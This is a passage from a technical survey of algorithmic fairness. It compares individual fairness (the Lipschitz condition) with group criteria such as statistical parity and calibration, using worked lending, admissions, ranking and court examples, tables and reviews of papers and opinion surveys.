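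In the cluster example with distance 1, the 90 low-credit minority members are interchangeable, so they must all get the same lottery, which gives each of them a high-credit stand-in with probability 8/9 and a low-credit one with probability 1/9. Suppose the best rule for the majority still shows the better offer only to people with high credit. The table compares people's chances of seeing that offer.

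| | People | Ordinary fair rule | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, low credit | 90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Minority, high credit | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority, low credit | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, high credit | 810 | 1 | 1 |
| Minority average | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Majority average | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average violation is 0.8, which equals the bound. The low-credit members of the majority have the strongest complaint, because they never see the better offer, while minority members at distance 0 from them usually do. With ε = 0, the bound is at least the Earthmover distance, so it is small mainly when the groups are close together and parity was nearly guaranteed anyway.

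It would be simpler to add parity to the original linear program and drop the conditions between groups, but this would let a bank fill the minority's share with its weakest applicants, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Stand-ins make that harder, because the method keeps them as close as possible to the people they represent. Dwork and colleagues also allow leaving out the second step, so that the bank has no say in how the rule treats the minority. They suggest this for a bank that knows little about the minority or has a special legal status because of past discrimination against the minority. They leave open how to handle several overlapping protected groups.

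### Adjusting the metric instead

The other route keeps the Lipschitz condition for every pair of individuals but replaces the metric with one that stays as close as possible to the original while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. Suppose the minority's SAT scores are distributed like the majority's but 150 points lower. Adding 150 points to each minority score makes the two distributions the same, so every rule that is fair under the new metric satisfies parity.

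Using stand-ins keeps the original metric, so anyone can calculate how far the rule departs from it. Adjusting the metric instead leaves no departures to calculate, so the only dispute is whether the new distances are right.

Dwork and colleagues think it natural to change distances between the groups and leave those within each group alone, apart from rescaling. This gives an absurd result in the cluster example, where 90% of the minority are low-credit and 90% of the majority are high-credit. If the clusters within each group stay at distance 1, the Earthmover distance between the groups can be 0 only if these two larger clusters coincide. The high-credit minority members then coincide with the low-credit majority members. A sensible adjustment would also have to shrink distances within the groups, which means giving creditworthiness less weight for everyone.

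### Is the conflict only apparent?

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that individual and group fairness are compatible principles, although much of the technical literature treats them as rivals and looks for a compromise. People who disagree about which measure to use usually disagree about why the groups differ, and each explanation can be expressed through either an individual or a group measure.

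In one of Binns's examples, a college finds that group A has lower SAT scores than group B. If the college concludes that unjust obstacles lowered A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can choose statistical parity or use a metric that counts a 1500 from A as equal to a 1600 from B. If it concludes instead that the difference comes from free choices, it can use the raw scores as its metric or choose equal calibration. This group criterion requires predicted probabilities to be equally accurate in both groups, so that about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate in each group. Binns applies the same reasoning to a bank whose records show women repaying less reliably, perhaps because clerks gave men more time to pay.

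On this view, the raw metric conflicts with statistical parity because the two rest on opposite assumptions. An adjusted metric would conflict with equal calibration for the same reason. Two group criteria can also conflict. In the debate about COMPAS, researchers found that equal calibration was incompatible with equal false positive rates.

Binns argues that an individually fair rule still generalizes from groups, though smaller ones, because it gives the same treatment to everyone with the same recorded features. This responds to a possible objection that individual fairness has a separate foundation, the idea that each person deserves to be judged as an individual and not as a member of a category. Judging people that way would require someone to look at circumstances that the data leave out.

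Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a result that seems to contradict Binns. They start from a finished model and look for the correction that achieves statistical parity with the smallest average squared change in predictions. Requiring the smallest change excludes constant rules, which trivially satisfy both kinds of fairness. The correction may depend on a person's group.

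They illustrate the correction with a college that predicts students' grade averages and admits equal numbers of men and women. At each percentile, the correction replaces the man's and the woman's predictions with their average. If the women's predictions are distributed like the men's but 0.4 higher, every man's prediction rises by 0.2 and every woman's falls by 0.2. A man and a woman who both started at 3.2 then end up at 3.4 and 3.0. If the distance between two students is the difference between their original predictions, these two are at distance 0, so their different corrected predictions violate the condition. Even if a regulator multiplied all distances by a million, the condition would still fail, because their distance would remain 0.

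A partial correction also violates the condition. Correcting halfway gives the two students predictions of 3.3 and 3.1, but the condition requires them to be equal. Xu and Strohmer prove that every optimal trade-off between accuracy and parity violates the condition, except the one that leaves the predictions unchanged. They assume that the original predictions don't already satisfy parity and that the correction covers every possible prediction in every group. Adding random noise doesn't help if the noise averages zero or has the same distribution in both groups.

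A looser version of individual fairness is easier to combine with parity. It requires only that people less than ε apart get results less than δ apart, so even people at distance 0 may get different results. If the correction moves nobody's result by more than L, results that start less than ε apart end up less than ε + 2L apart. Full parity is therefore compatible with this version whenever δ is at least ε + 2L. In the example L is 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the college needs δ = 0.5. If it accepts only δ = 0.3, it can make half the correction and remove half the disparity.

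With real data, the guarantee can be very weak. Xu and Strohmer applied the correction to predicted grades for 20,454 law students, with white and non-white students as the groups. For a linear model, they estimated L at 0.96, so full parity would require δ to exceed ε by about 1.9 on the scale of the predicted grades. The guarantee would then allow nearly identical students to end up as much as about 1.9 apart. The estimate of L is a worst-case bound, and most students' predicted grades probably change much less.

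The theorem can be reconciled with Binns because its distances come from the original predictions and ignore group membership. It therefore describes the raw metric, which Binns also considers incompatible with statistical parity. Xu and Strohmer observe that their correction treats similar people similarly in another sense, since people with the same rank within their own group get the same result. Under a metric based on those ranks, the man and woman at the same percentile are at distance 0, and the correction treats them alike.

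Binns goes too far in suggesting that a college could equally well choose either measure once it has settled its assumptions. By the Earthmover theorem, an adjusted metric guarantees parity only if the adjustment brings the two groups' whole distributions together. Suppose A's scores are 150 points lower than B's and the college attributes 100 of those points to injustice. After the adjustment, A is still 50 points behind, and a fair rule may still favour B. If the law requires equal admission rates anyway, that requirement conflicts with individual fairness under a metric the college believes is correct. Binns does describe the two explanations as ends of a spectrum, and most colleges will be somewhere in the middle.

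Equal calibration doesn't guarantee individual fairness under the raw metric either. If 70% of women and 80% of men repay their loans, a bank could predict a 70% chance of repayment for every woman and 80% for every man. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a woman and a man with the same repayment record would get different predictions.

### Methods that pursue both

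Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness, including "Fairness Through Awareness". About 60% of the methods act during training. They typically minimize

prediction loss + λ_G · (gap between groups) + λ_I · (differences between similar people),

where the weights λ_G and λ_I determine how much each kind of unfairness counts. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose such weights. Only 56% of the works had public code, and most of the experiments used the same few data sets. One dissenting proposal, "accurate fairness", asks that similar people's treatment agree with the true outcomes, and suggests that some conflicts come from biased data and not from the mathematics.

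Experiments show a trade-off between group and individual fairness. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes how Zhou tested the case where groups are far apart by applying a tool for removing group disparities to Adult, a data set about Americans' incomes. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite Zhou's work as evidence that improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse. Zuo and Khalili face the same difficulty when they add statistical parity to their randomized cutoffs, with a separate classifier for each group. Exact parity can leave their optimization problem with no solution, so they allow an adjustable tolerance.

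*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) presents models that connect people in a graph and spread information along the links, which makes the predictions for linked people more similar. Some of the graphs link similar people, one is designed for parity between groups, and others combine the two. On a German data set of 1,000 borrowers, with young people as the protected group, the models reduced both the gap between groups and the inconsistency between neighbours by 33%, with a 2% loss of accuracy.

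The averages over three data sets are less encouraging. The table shows changes from ordinary logistic regression, in percentage points except in the last column. Inconsistency is the average difference between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for the five most similar people. The Lipschitz ratio is the distance between two people's treatments divided by the distance between the two people, taken at the 99th percentile of all pairs.

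| Graph | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Inconsistency | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −1.7 | −13.2 | −4.5 | −0.006 |
| Everyone within a fixed distance | −1.4 | −5.8 | −0.8 | −0.002 |
| Parity graph | −2.7 | −11.0 | −1.7 | −0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours and parity | −1.6 | +0.9 | −2.7 | +0.002 |
| Fixed distance and parity | −0.1 | +6.4 | −0.5 | +0.002 |

The nearest-neighbour graph reduced the gap between groups the most, even though it isn't designed to produce parity. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain that people's nearest neighbours often include members of both groups, so making neighbours' predictions more alike also brings the groups' predictions closer. This fits the Earthmover theorem, under which treating similar people similarly produces parity when the groups are close. The combined graphs, which were meant to serve both individual fairness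 and parity, increased the gap, though the results varied by about five points. The Lipschitz ratio hardly changed under any graph, so there is little sign that the method helped the worst-treated pairs.

Randomization can also spread the burden of a group requirement more evenly across individuals. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, consider rankings that must include enough women near the top. In their small example, four men and four women compete, and under the quota the men lose three places in total compared with a ranking by merit. Under the best single ranking, one man loses two places, another loses one, and the other two lose none. A lottery over several rankings that all satisfy the quota keeps the total loss the same but gives each man an expected loss of 0.75 places.

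García-Soriano and Bonchi also tested the method on the top 1,000 men and top 1,000 women in an Indian engineering entrance exam, where only four women had scored among the top 100. With a quota of roughly 30% women at every point in the ranking, the worst-off person lost 358 places under the best single ranking, but an average of 186 under the lottery. The lottery lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than 1%. Because 186 is an average, someone can still lose more places in a particular draw. They measure harm by comparing each person's position with a ranking by merit, rather than with the treatment of similar people, so their lottery can still give two people with almost equal scores very different expected positions if they belong to different groups.

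## When proportional, merit-based and threshold rules satisfy the condition

Banks, courts and employers rarely find their decision rules with a linear program. They usually set a cutoff, prefer the better candidate, or divide what they have in proportion to a score. Each of these rules satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric, because anyone can build a metric from a rule M by defining

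d(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).

If the metric is built from the decision rule itself, the condition only requires that a number not exceed itself. Suppose a bank approves exactly those applicants whose surnames begin with A to M. The metric built from this rule puts two people at distance 0 if their surnames fall in the same half of the alphabet and at distance 1 otherwise. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and the bank treats similar people alike under it.

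So showing that a rule is individually fair under some metric means nothing unless someone can justify the metric without appealing to the rule. For lending or hiring, an obvious choice is a metric based on merit, such as the difference between two loan applicants' chances of repaying. Only some familiar rules are individually fair under such a metric.

### How fast a chance may change with merit

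Suppose each applicant x has a merit score u(x) between 0 and 1, and the metric is d(x, y) = c|u(x) − u(y)|. A rule gives an applicant with merit u a chance f(u) of selection. With total variation as the treatment distance, the rule satisfies the condition if f never changes by more than c per unit of merit. If f changes faster than that anywhere, some pair of applicants with close merit scores violates the condition. The table applies this test with c = 1.

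| Rule | Steepest slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 30% chance | 0 | Passes |
| Chance equals merit | 1 | Passes |
| S-shaped curve from 12% to 88% | 1 | Passes |
| Chance equals merit squared | 2 | Fails for unequal pairs whose merits add up to more than 1 |
| Approval from 0.5 upward, refusal below | Unlimited | Fails |

For a known list of applicants, the bank only has to compare neighbours when ranked by merit. If the change between each pair of neighbours is within the limit, the change between any two applicants is too. For 1,000 applicants, this takes 999 comparisons instead of 499,500.

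The test doesn't check whether better applicants get higher chances, so a rule that favours the worst applicants can still pass, like the reflected scores in Räz's examples. It also assumes that an applicant's chance depends only on their own merit, which isn't true when people compete for the same place.

### Choosing people in proportion to their chance of being the best

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) studies an employer who repeatedly hires one person from several groups without knowing how good each group's members are. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. The paper proposes calibrated fairness, which requires the employer to pick each candidate with probability equal to the chance that the candidate would turn out to be the best, with ties broken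 at random.

In one example, a steady candidate always performs at level 1, while an erratic candidate performs at level 2 with probability 0.4 and at level 0 with probability 0.6. The steady candidate has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, so an employer who cares only about averages always hires the steady candidate. Calibrated fairness requires hiring the erratic candidate 40% of the time, because the erratic candidate would perform better 40% of the time.

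Liu and colleagues measure similarity by comparing quality distributions, the lists of probabilities for each level of performance. They describe calibrated fairness informally as a stronger form of treating similar people similarly, since it also requires an employer to treat dissimilar people differently and in the right direction. What they prove is more limited. If π(i) is candidate i's chance of being picked and r_i is that candidate's quality distribution, then

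|π(i) − π(j)| ≤ 2 D_tv(r_i, r_j).

Calibrated fairness therefore implies individual fairness under the metric d(i, j) = 2 D_tv(r_i, r_j). The theorem is about an employer who acts on current beliefs about quality, but the same reasoning works when the employer knows the true distributions.

If the candidates' performances are independent, i's and j's chances of being the best differ by at most twice the total variation distance between their quality distributions. Replacing i's distribution with j's changes the probability of any event, including "i is the best" and "j is the best", by at most that distance. The two chances are equal after the replacement, so they were at most twice that distance apart before it.

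The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose Ana performs at level 1 with probability 0.9 and at level 2 with probability 0.1, while Ben performs at level 1 with probability 0.9 and at level 0 with probability 0.1. Their distributions are 0.1 apart. They tie 81% of the time and Ana wins otherwise, so calibrated fairness gives Ana a chance of 0.595 and Ben 0.405, a gap of 0.19. When quality is a yes-or-no matter, such as repaying a loan, the factor isn't needed. For two borrowers with repayment rates r₁ and r₂, the gap is the chance that only the first repays minus the chance that only the second does:

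r₁(1 − r₂) − r₂(1 − r₁) = r₁ − r₂.

Whether this metric is reasonable depends on the case. Total variation distance measures how little two performance distributions overlap, not how far apart the performances are. If Ana always performs at 0.71 and Ben always at 0.70, their distributions do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1 before doubling. Calibrated fairness picks Ana every time, which satisfies the condition under this metric. Under the Earthmover distance from the previous section, the two are only 0.01 apart, and the same rule violates the condition. Liu and colleagues call the choice of distance crucial for this reason.

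The employer also has to learn the distributions. Liu and colleagues use a version of Thompson sampling, in which the employer draws a hypothetical performance for each candidate from current beliefs and picks the candidate with the highest draw. They add an initial phase in which everyone has the same chance of being picked, so nobody can be treated unfairly before there is evidence. With high probability, the procedure then satisfies the inequality above in every round, up to a small slack. The total shortfall from calibrated fairness over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T increases.

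### Never favouring the worse candidate

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced meritocratic fairness, which requires that a worse candidate never have a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. Merit here means expected quality, such as the probability of repaying a loan.

Meritocratic fairness and individual fairness don't imply each other. Suppose a bank has one loan and two applicants, who would repay with probabilities 0.71 and 0.70. Meritocratic fairness allows the bank to always choose the stronger applicant, but individual fairness under the metric |r₁ − r₂| limits the gap between their chances to one percentage point. If the repayment probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.5, the bank could give the stronger applicant a 40% chance and the weaker one 60%. This is individually fair, because the gap of 0.2 is within the distance of 0.4, but it violates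 meritocratic fairness by favouring the weaker applicant. Meritocratic fairness restricts the direction in which chances change with merit, while individual fairness restricts how fast they change, so a rule whose chances rise slowly enough with merit satisfies both.

Calibrated fairness can violate meritocratic fairness too. If the erratic candidate in the earlier example performed at 1.1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise, their average would be only 0.66, but calibrated fairness would still favour them over the steady candidate.

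Meritocratic fairness implies individual fairness under one metric, which puts two people at distance 0 if they have equal merit and at distance 1 otherwise. Individual fairness then requires equal chances only for people of exactly equal merit. Joseph and colleagues mention this requirement as a weaker version of their own definition, and note that it is a special case of the definition by Dwork and colleagues. Like the absolute version that Räz examined, it protects very few people when exact ties are rare.

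A bank that knows everyone's merit loses nothing by being meritocratic, since it wants the best applicant anyway. Joseph and colleagues show that the requirement substantially reduces the bank's returns when it still has to learn who is better. The bank must give two groups of applicants the same chance until it has enough evidence to tell which is better. Suppose it can't yet distinguish group A from B or B from C, although it already knows that A is better than C. It must treat A and B alike and B and C alike, so A and C also get the same chance. Their algorithm treats all groups linked in this way alike until new evidence distinguishes some of them from all the rest.

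With k groups, an ordinary learning algorithm starts to do clearly better than chance after a number of rounds proportional to k, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. For ten groups, that means 10 rounds versus 1,000, up to constants. The gap can be far larger when the bank also uses information about each applicant. If applicants repay exactly when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no earlier default, a fair algorithm may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions.

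These lower bounds also hold for the weaker version, which protects only people of equal merit. So even a very permissive form of individual fairness can hurt performance if nobody knows the metric. Dwork and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that someone supplies the metric.

Fleisher objects to merit-based definitions because oppression affects how merit is distributed, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the effects of oppression. Joseph and colleagues use a separate formula for each group to estimate expected quality from data. For example, test scores might count for less among wealthy students who can hire tutors. This corrects data that misrepresent merit, but it doesn't help someone who is actually less likely to repay a loan because of past discrimination. A metric based on repayment has the same limitation.

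### Sharp cutoffs

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend threshold rules, which estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everybody. Their argument weighs expected benefits against expected harms. Suppose a court must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, and the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention. Detaining someone with risk r then has an expected net benefit of 2r − 1, measured in units of the harm of one detention. This is positive when r is above 0.5, so the court should detain exactly the defendants above that cutoff.

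A court that follows this rule judges everyone by the same standard and cannot act on prejudice against a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that the cutoff can serve each community's interests, because a defendant's community often bears most of the harm from crime and detention. They concede that a single cutoff may be wrong if detention harms some groups more than others, or if a lender has too little money to lend to all qualified borrowers.

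*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends treating "similarly risky people similarly", which sounds like individual fairness. Like Fairness Through Awareness, it also supports taking protected attributes into account. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so an accurate comparison of risk has to consider gender. But a threshold rule treats people alike only if they are on the same side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a court would release a defendant with a risk of 0.499 and detain one with a risk of 0.501, even though their risks are almost identical.

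Like any yes-or-no rule, a threshold rule satisfies the condition under total variation distance only if people who get different answers are at least 1 apart under the metric d. If d = c|r − r′|, the risks of the people the court sees must have a gap of at least 1/c around the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and nobody has a risk between 0.45 and 0.55, the rule satisfies the condition when c is 10. But the same metric then allows any difference in treatment between people whose risks differ by 0.1 or more.

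As in Xue and colleagues' analysis, randomizing only near the cutoff would add little to the average loss. If the court raised the probability of detention evenly from 0 at a risk of 0.4 to 1 at a risk of 0.6, the rule would be individually fair for c = 5. The expected loss would be greatest for people with risks of 0.45 and 0.55, at 2.5% of the loss assigned to a detention.

Few people would want a court to decide this way, however. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) support lotteries for scarce goods but reject them in criminal justice because, they argue, a court should judge each defendant individually, not by comparison with others. If they are right, the Lipschitz condition is the wrong requirement for a court, since it only constrains how people are treated relative to one another.

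Age limits raise the same difficulty. Suppose the driving age is 16 and, under the metric, each year of age difference adds a distance of 0.5. Two teenagers born a day apart, on either side of the limit, are then only about 0.001 from each other. To satisfy the condition, the state would have to hand out licences by lottery, with a chance that rises from 0 at 15 to 1 at 17. Learner's permits, which allow only supervised driving, make the steps less harsh, but total variation distance doesn't measure harshness. If everyone just below an age limit gets a permit and everyone just above it gets a full licence, the distance between their treatments is still 1.

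A legislator could adopt a metric that puts the two teenagers at distance 1. The best reasons for a fixed age limit are that everyone can know it and no official has discretion in applying it. These are good reasons, but they don't show that the two teenagers differ as drivers. The metric would come from the rule, as with the surnames, so satisfying the condition would not strengthen the case for the rule.

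*Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, by Berg, discusses three decisions between 2005 and 2012 in which the US Supreme Court restricted the punishments that juveniles may receive, using age as an imperfect stand-in for culpability. Some juveniles therefore get less punishment than they deserve. A metric based on culpability would put some of them very close to adults who are punished much more severely.

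In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) conclude from a formal analysis that the maxim of treating like cases alike isn't empty. They derive from it Aristotle's principle of proportionality and a principle of legal integrity proposed by Ronald Dworkin. They object that the maxim decides far more cases than people would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. Johnson (2018) was harsher in an earlier draft with the same title, calling the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious". According to Fleisher, Johnson and Jordan also found that plausible weaker versions without a metric do little to promote justice.

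The age examples support the milder verdict. With an independently justified metric, the Lipschitz condition has real consequences, and some are unacceptable. It is probably sensible to treat the condition as one consideration that a clear and useful limit can outweigh.

### Merit that nobody knows exactly

Some cutoffs look arbitrary mainly because the scores are unreliable. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) consider two job applicants with grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The grades are weak evidence that the first applicant is better, so always ranking that applicant first would be very unfair. Singh et al. propose the axiom that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ or more, a fair rule should treat A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more.

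For longer rankings, they require that, for every k, each person's chance of being placed in the top k be at least the probability that the person belongs there. An employer can again use Thompson sampling to achieve this, drawing a merit for each applicant from its beliefs and ranking applicants by the results. When there is only one place, this gives each applicant the same chance as calibrated fairness.

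The definition often produces similar treatment without needing a similarity metric. Suppose the employer's beliefs about the two applicants' merits follow independent bell curves centred on 3.9 and 3.8. The table shows how the result depends on the spread of the curves. The last column gives the limit from the earlier theorem, which is twice the total variation distance between the curves.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the 3.9 applicant ranks first | Gap between the two chances | Limit |
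|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.98 |

As the evidence improves, the rule becomes a strict ranking. Singh and colleagues accept this because they think a small difference in merit justifies putting the better person first once the difference is certain. With a metric based on merit, Dwork and colleagues' condition would still require similar chances. The two approaches therefore agree about the 3.9 and 3.8 applicants only while the employer is unsure of their merit.

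They can also disagree under uncertainty if merits are correlated. Suppose an employer thinks Ana's and Ben's merits are equally likely to be 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 1. Each has merit 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so a metric that compares their individual distributions puts them at distance 0. But Ben has more merit in two of the three cases, so the axiom requires ranking him first two thirds of the time. The example is artificial, but Singh and colleagues expect merits to be correlated in practice, for instance because students in the same class benefit from the same grade inflation.

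Because full fairness can make the ranking much less useful to the employer, Singh and colleagues also define a partial version. An employer is φ-fair if each applicant gets at least a fraction φ of the chance that full fairness would require. An employer can achieve this by using the fair ranking with probability φ and a strict ranking by expected merit otherwise. But the strict ranking again gives applicants with similar expected merit very different chances of ranking first. With φ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the 3.9 applicant ranks first 78% of the time, and the gap of 0.56 is far above the limit of 0.16. Singh and colleagues also give a linear program that finds a better compromise for the employer.

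Their example of a job portal that recommends one candidate shows most clearly how full fairness can lower expected merit. Suppose one majority candidate is known to have merit 1. One of ten minority candidates is known to have merit 1.1 and the others merit 0, but which one has merit 1.1 is unknown. A portal that maximizes expected merit recommends the majority candidate. Under the fair rule, each minority candidate has a 10% chance of being recommended and the majority candidate has none, because that candidate is certainly not the best. Expected merit falls from 1 to 0.11.

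Singh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a fair portal has a strong incentive to find out more about the minority candidates. Full information would raise its result from 0.11 to 1.1, while an unconstrained portal would gain only 0.1. But until the portal finds out more, a good candidate loses every chance. The rule also violates meritocratic fairness if merit means expected quality.

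In trials with film recommendations and with a system that recommended papers to people attending a 2020 conference, Singh and colleagues found that a high degree of fairness made the recommendations only slightly less useful to users. Those decisions were numerous and had low stakes. The researchers concede that a lottery feels less fair when it happens once and a job depends on it.

This approach still requires the value judgments that make a metric hard to build. Someone must define merit and decide how the data relate to it. For example, an admissions officer may believe that tutoring inflates wealthy applicants' test scores. The officer would state how likely each level of ability is, given an applicant's score and wealth, instead of subtracting points. Those estimates may be easier to discuss and check than a distance between two people, but biased beliefs would produce biased rankings.

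Uncertainty can also differ between groups. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) argues that ranking people by their estimated chance of being suitable is then unfair. Suppose an employer has ten applicants from a familiar group, five with a 90% chance of being suitable and five with a 10% chance, and ten from an unfamiliar group, each with a 50% chance. Each group should contain about five suitable people. If the employer invites the five highest-rated applicants, it finds most of the suitable people in the familiar group and none in the other. The proposed remedy is to fill places so that suitable people in both groups have nearly the same chance of being invited. Here the employer might invite two people from the familiar group and three from the other.

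### Lotteries weighted by the strength of a claim

Jain and colleagues reach a similar position from moral philosophy. They follow John Broome, who argued that people can have claims to a scarce good, based on need or merit, and that a slightly weaker claim still counts. In their example, two patients need the same kidney and would survive with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. Giving it to the first patient without a lottery ignores the second patient's claim. A lottery weighted by these probabilities gives them chances of 51% and 49%, which is individually fair under the metric |r₁ − r₂|.

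The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims are very unequal. If two patients' survival probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the second may still win the kidney. Individual fairness doesn't settle this dispute, because the patients are 0.98 apart and the condition allows the weighted lottery and many other rules. It doesn't quite allow the hospital to guarantee the first patient the kidney.

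Jain and colleagues respond to Hooker by randomizing only near the cutoff. Suppose a bank has 300 loans and 1,000 applicants. It gives 150 loans to the 150 strongest applicants and allocates the other 150 by lottery among the next 300. In their simulations, such lotteries reduced the decision maker's expected benefit by less than five percentage points, and also reduced the share of people whom every decision maker turned down.

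This replaces one sudden drop in the chance of a loan with two smaller ones. The 150th applicant is certain of a loan and the 151st has roughly an even chance, while the 450th has a reasonable chance and the 451st has none. The Lipschitz condition fails at both cutoffs unless the metric puts the applicants on either side far enough apart. The clipped linear lottery from the earlier section on the condition avoids these drops because the chance of a loan falls gradually from 1 to 0.

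### How people rate the different rules

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked Americans how a lender should divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. The pairs of rates were 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, and 100% and 20%. Participants rated three decisions: an equal split, a split in proportion to the repayment rates, and giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. The first experiment had 200 participants, and the second, which also mentioned the applicants' race, had 1,800.

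Meritocratic fairness allows all three decisions, since none gives the weaker applicant more. Calibrated fairness allows only one division, which Saxena and colleagues represent by the proportional split. Whether a decision satisfies individual fairness depends on the metric. If d = |r₁ − r₂| and the treatment distance is the difference in shares, the equal split always passes. Giving everything to one applicant creates a difference of 1, so it passes only if one applicant is certain to repay and the other is certain to default, which isn't true of any of the four pairs.

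The proportional split gives the applicants shares of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The condition is therefore

|r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂) ≤ |r₁ − r₂|.

If the rates differ, this holds exactly when r₁ + r₂ is at least 1. All four pairs in the experiment meet this requirement, and the table adds a fifth that doesn't. The last column shows the exact chances under Liu and colleagues' definition if the loan went to the applicant more likely to turn out the better borrower.

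| Repayment rates | Largest gap allowed | Proportional split | Gap | Calibrated fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 5 points | 52.4% and 47.6% | 4.8 points | 52.5% and 47.5% |
| 70% and 40% | 30 points | 63.6% and 36.4% | 27.3 points | 65% and 35% |
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 90% and 10% | 80 points | 90% and 10% |
| 100% and 20% | 80 points | 83.3% and 16.7% | 66.7 points | 90% and 10% |
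| 30% and 10% | 20 points | 75% and 25% | 50 points | 60% and 40% |

Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their proportional split differs from the formal rule. The two would match if the numbers measured how often each candidate beats the other, as in a model of contests that Liu and colleagues also study. Repayment rates don't measure this, because both borrowers may repay.

The result for two applicants extends to larger pools. Suppose a bank has k loans and gives each applicant a chance proportional to their repayment rate. If no chance exceeds 1, the bank satisfies the condition when the rates add up to at least k. A bank with 1,000 applicants and 300 loans therefore satisfies it if the average repayment rate is at least 30%.

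In such a competition, each person's share depends on who else applies. An applicant with a 40% repayment rate gets 36% of the money when competing against someone with a 70% rate, but 80% against someone with a 10% rate. Dwork and colleagues' decision rule gives each person one list of probabilities, regardless of who else is in the pool. To apply their condition here, one has to treat each pair as a separate population. Two applicants with the same rate can still get very different shares if they are in different pairs.

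When the rates were 55% and 50%, participants rated the equal split as fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant. When the rates were further apart, they preferred the proportional split to the equal one. Participants were more willing to give the whole loan to the stronger applicant when that person was Black, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as support for affirmative action. In a later version with three experiments, some of which mentioned gender, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) again found that people tended to prefer calibrated fairness.

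The ratings don't show that people prefer calibrated fairness to individual fairness. In all four cases, the proportional split also satisfies meritocratic fairness and individual fairness under the metric |r₁ − r₂|, so someone who believed in either could have chosen it. A pair such as 30% and 10% would be more informative, because individual fairness allows at most a 60–40 split, while the proportional split is 75–25. The experiment also let the lender divide the money, so the ratings may not apply to a lottery in which one applicant gets nothing.

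Newer surveys cover more measures and find little agreement. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), researchers explained several measures to 18 people without special training and asked them to rank the measures. Nine put an individual measure first, and seven chose one that compares subgroups. The individual measures included consistency, which checks whether people with similar data get similar predictions. Four participants required a perfect score on an individual measure, while two required no gap between groups or subgroups.

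*I think this is fair* (2025) also found that consistency was popular with participants, although AI experts appear to use it less often. One participant gave group measures little priority because "the individual fairness is what matters". But participants' choices included both individual and group measures, and many wanted to define their own.

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants in a job-matching study into five clusters by their preferences. Two clusters didn't prefer fairness measures to other performance measures, and the other three preferred different fairness measures. *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, a survey of US adults, found that judgments depend on which service is being allocated and who receives it, and that they differ between political parties. Its sample wasn't representative, and respondents had to choose between two options.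 The survey also warns against treating public opinion as a way to make models fair. A regulator could still use such surveys to find out where people are likely to resist a proposed metric.

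## Counterfactual and preference-based comparisons between individuals

Merit-based criteria need a scale on which to rank people, but other criteria also judge a decision rule person by person without one. Some compare a person with an imagined version of the same person who has a different race or gender. Others depend on whether anyone would prefer what someone else got.

### Equal treatment of equals

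Equal treatment of equals, a principle from the economics of fair division, is the least demanding of these criteria. It requires that people who are the same in every relevant respect get the same chances, so it constrains only pairs at distance 0.

Individual fairness implies that equals are treated alike under the same metric, because it requires identical treatment for people at distance 0. The converse fails, because a bank can treat all equals alike and still approve one applicant while refusing another who is almost as likely to repay. With total variation as the treatment distance, the two criteria coincide if the metric puts any two people who aren't equals at distance 1.

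The main objection, which Räz raised about a similar requirement, is that the more a bank records about people, the fewer exact matches it finds between them. Causal discrimination and counterfactual fairness avoid this by comparing each person with a hypothetical match.

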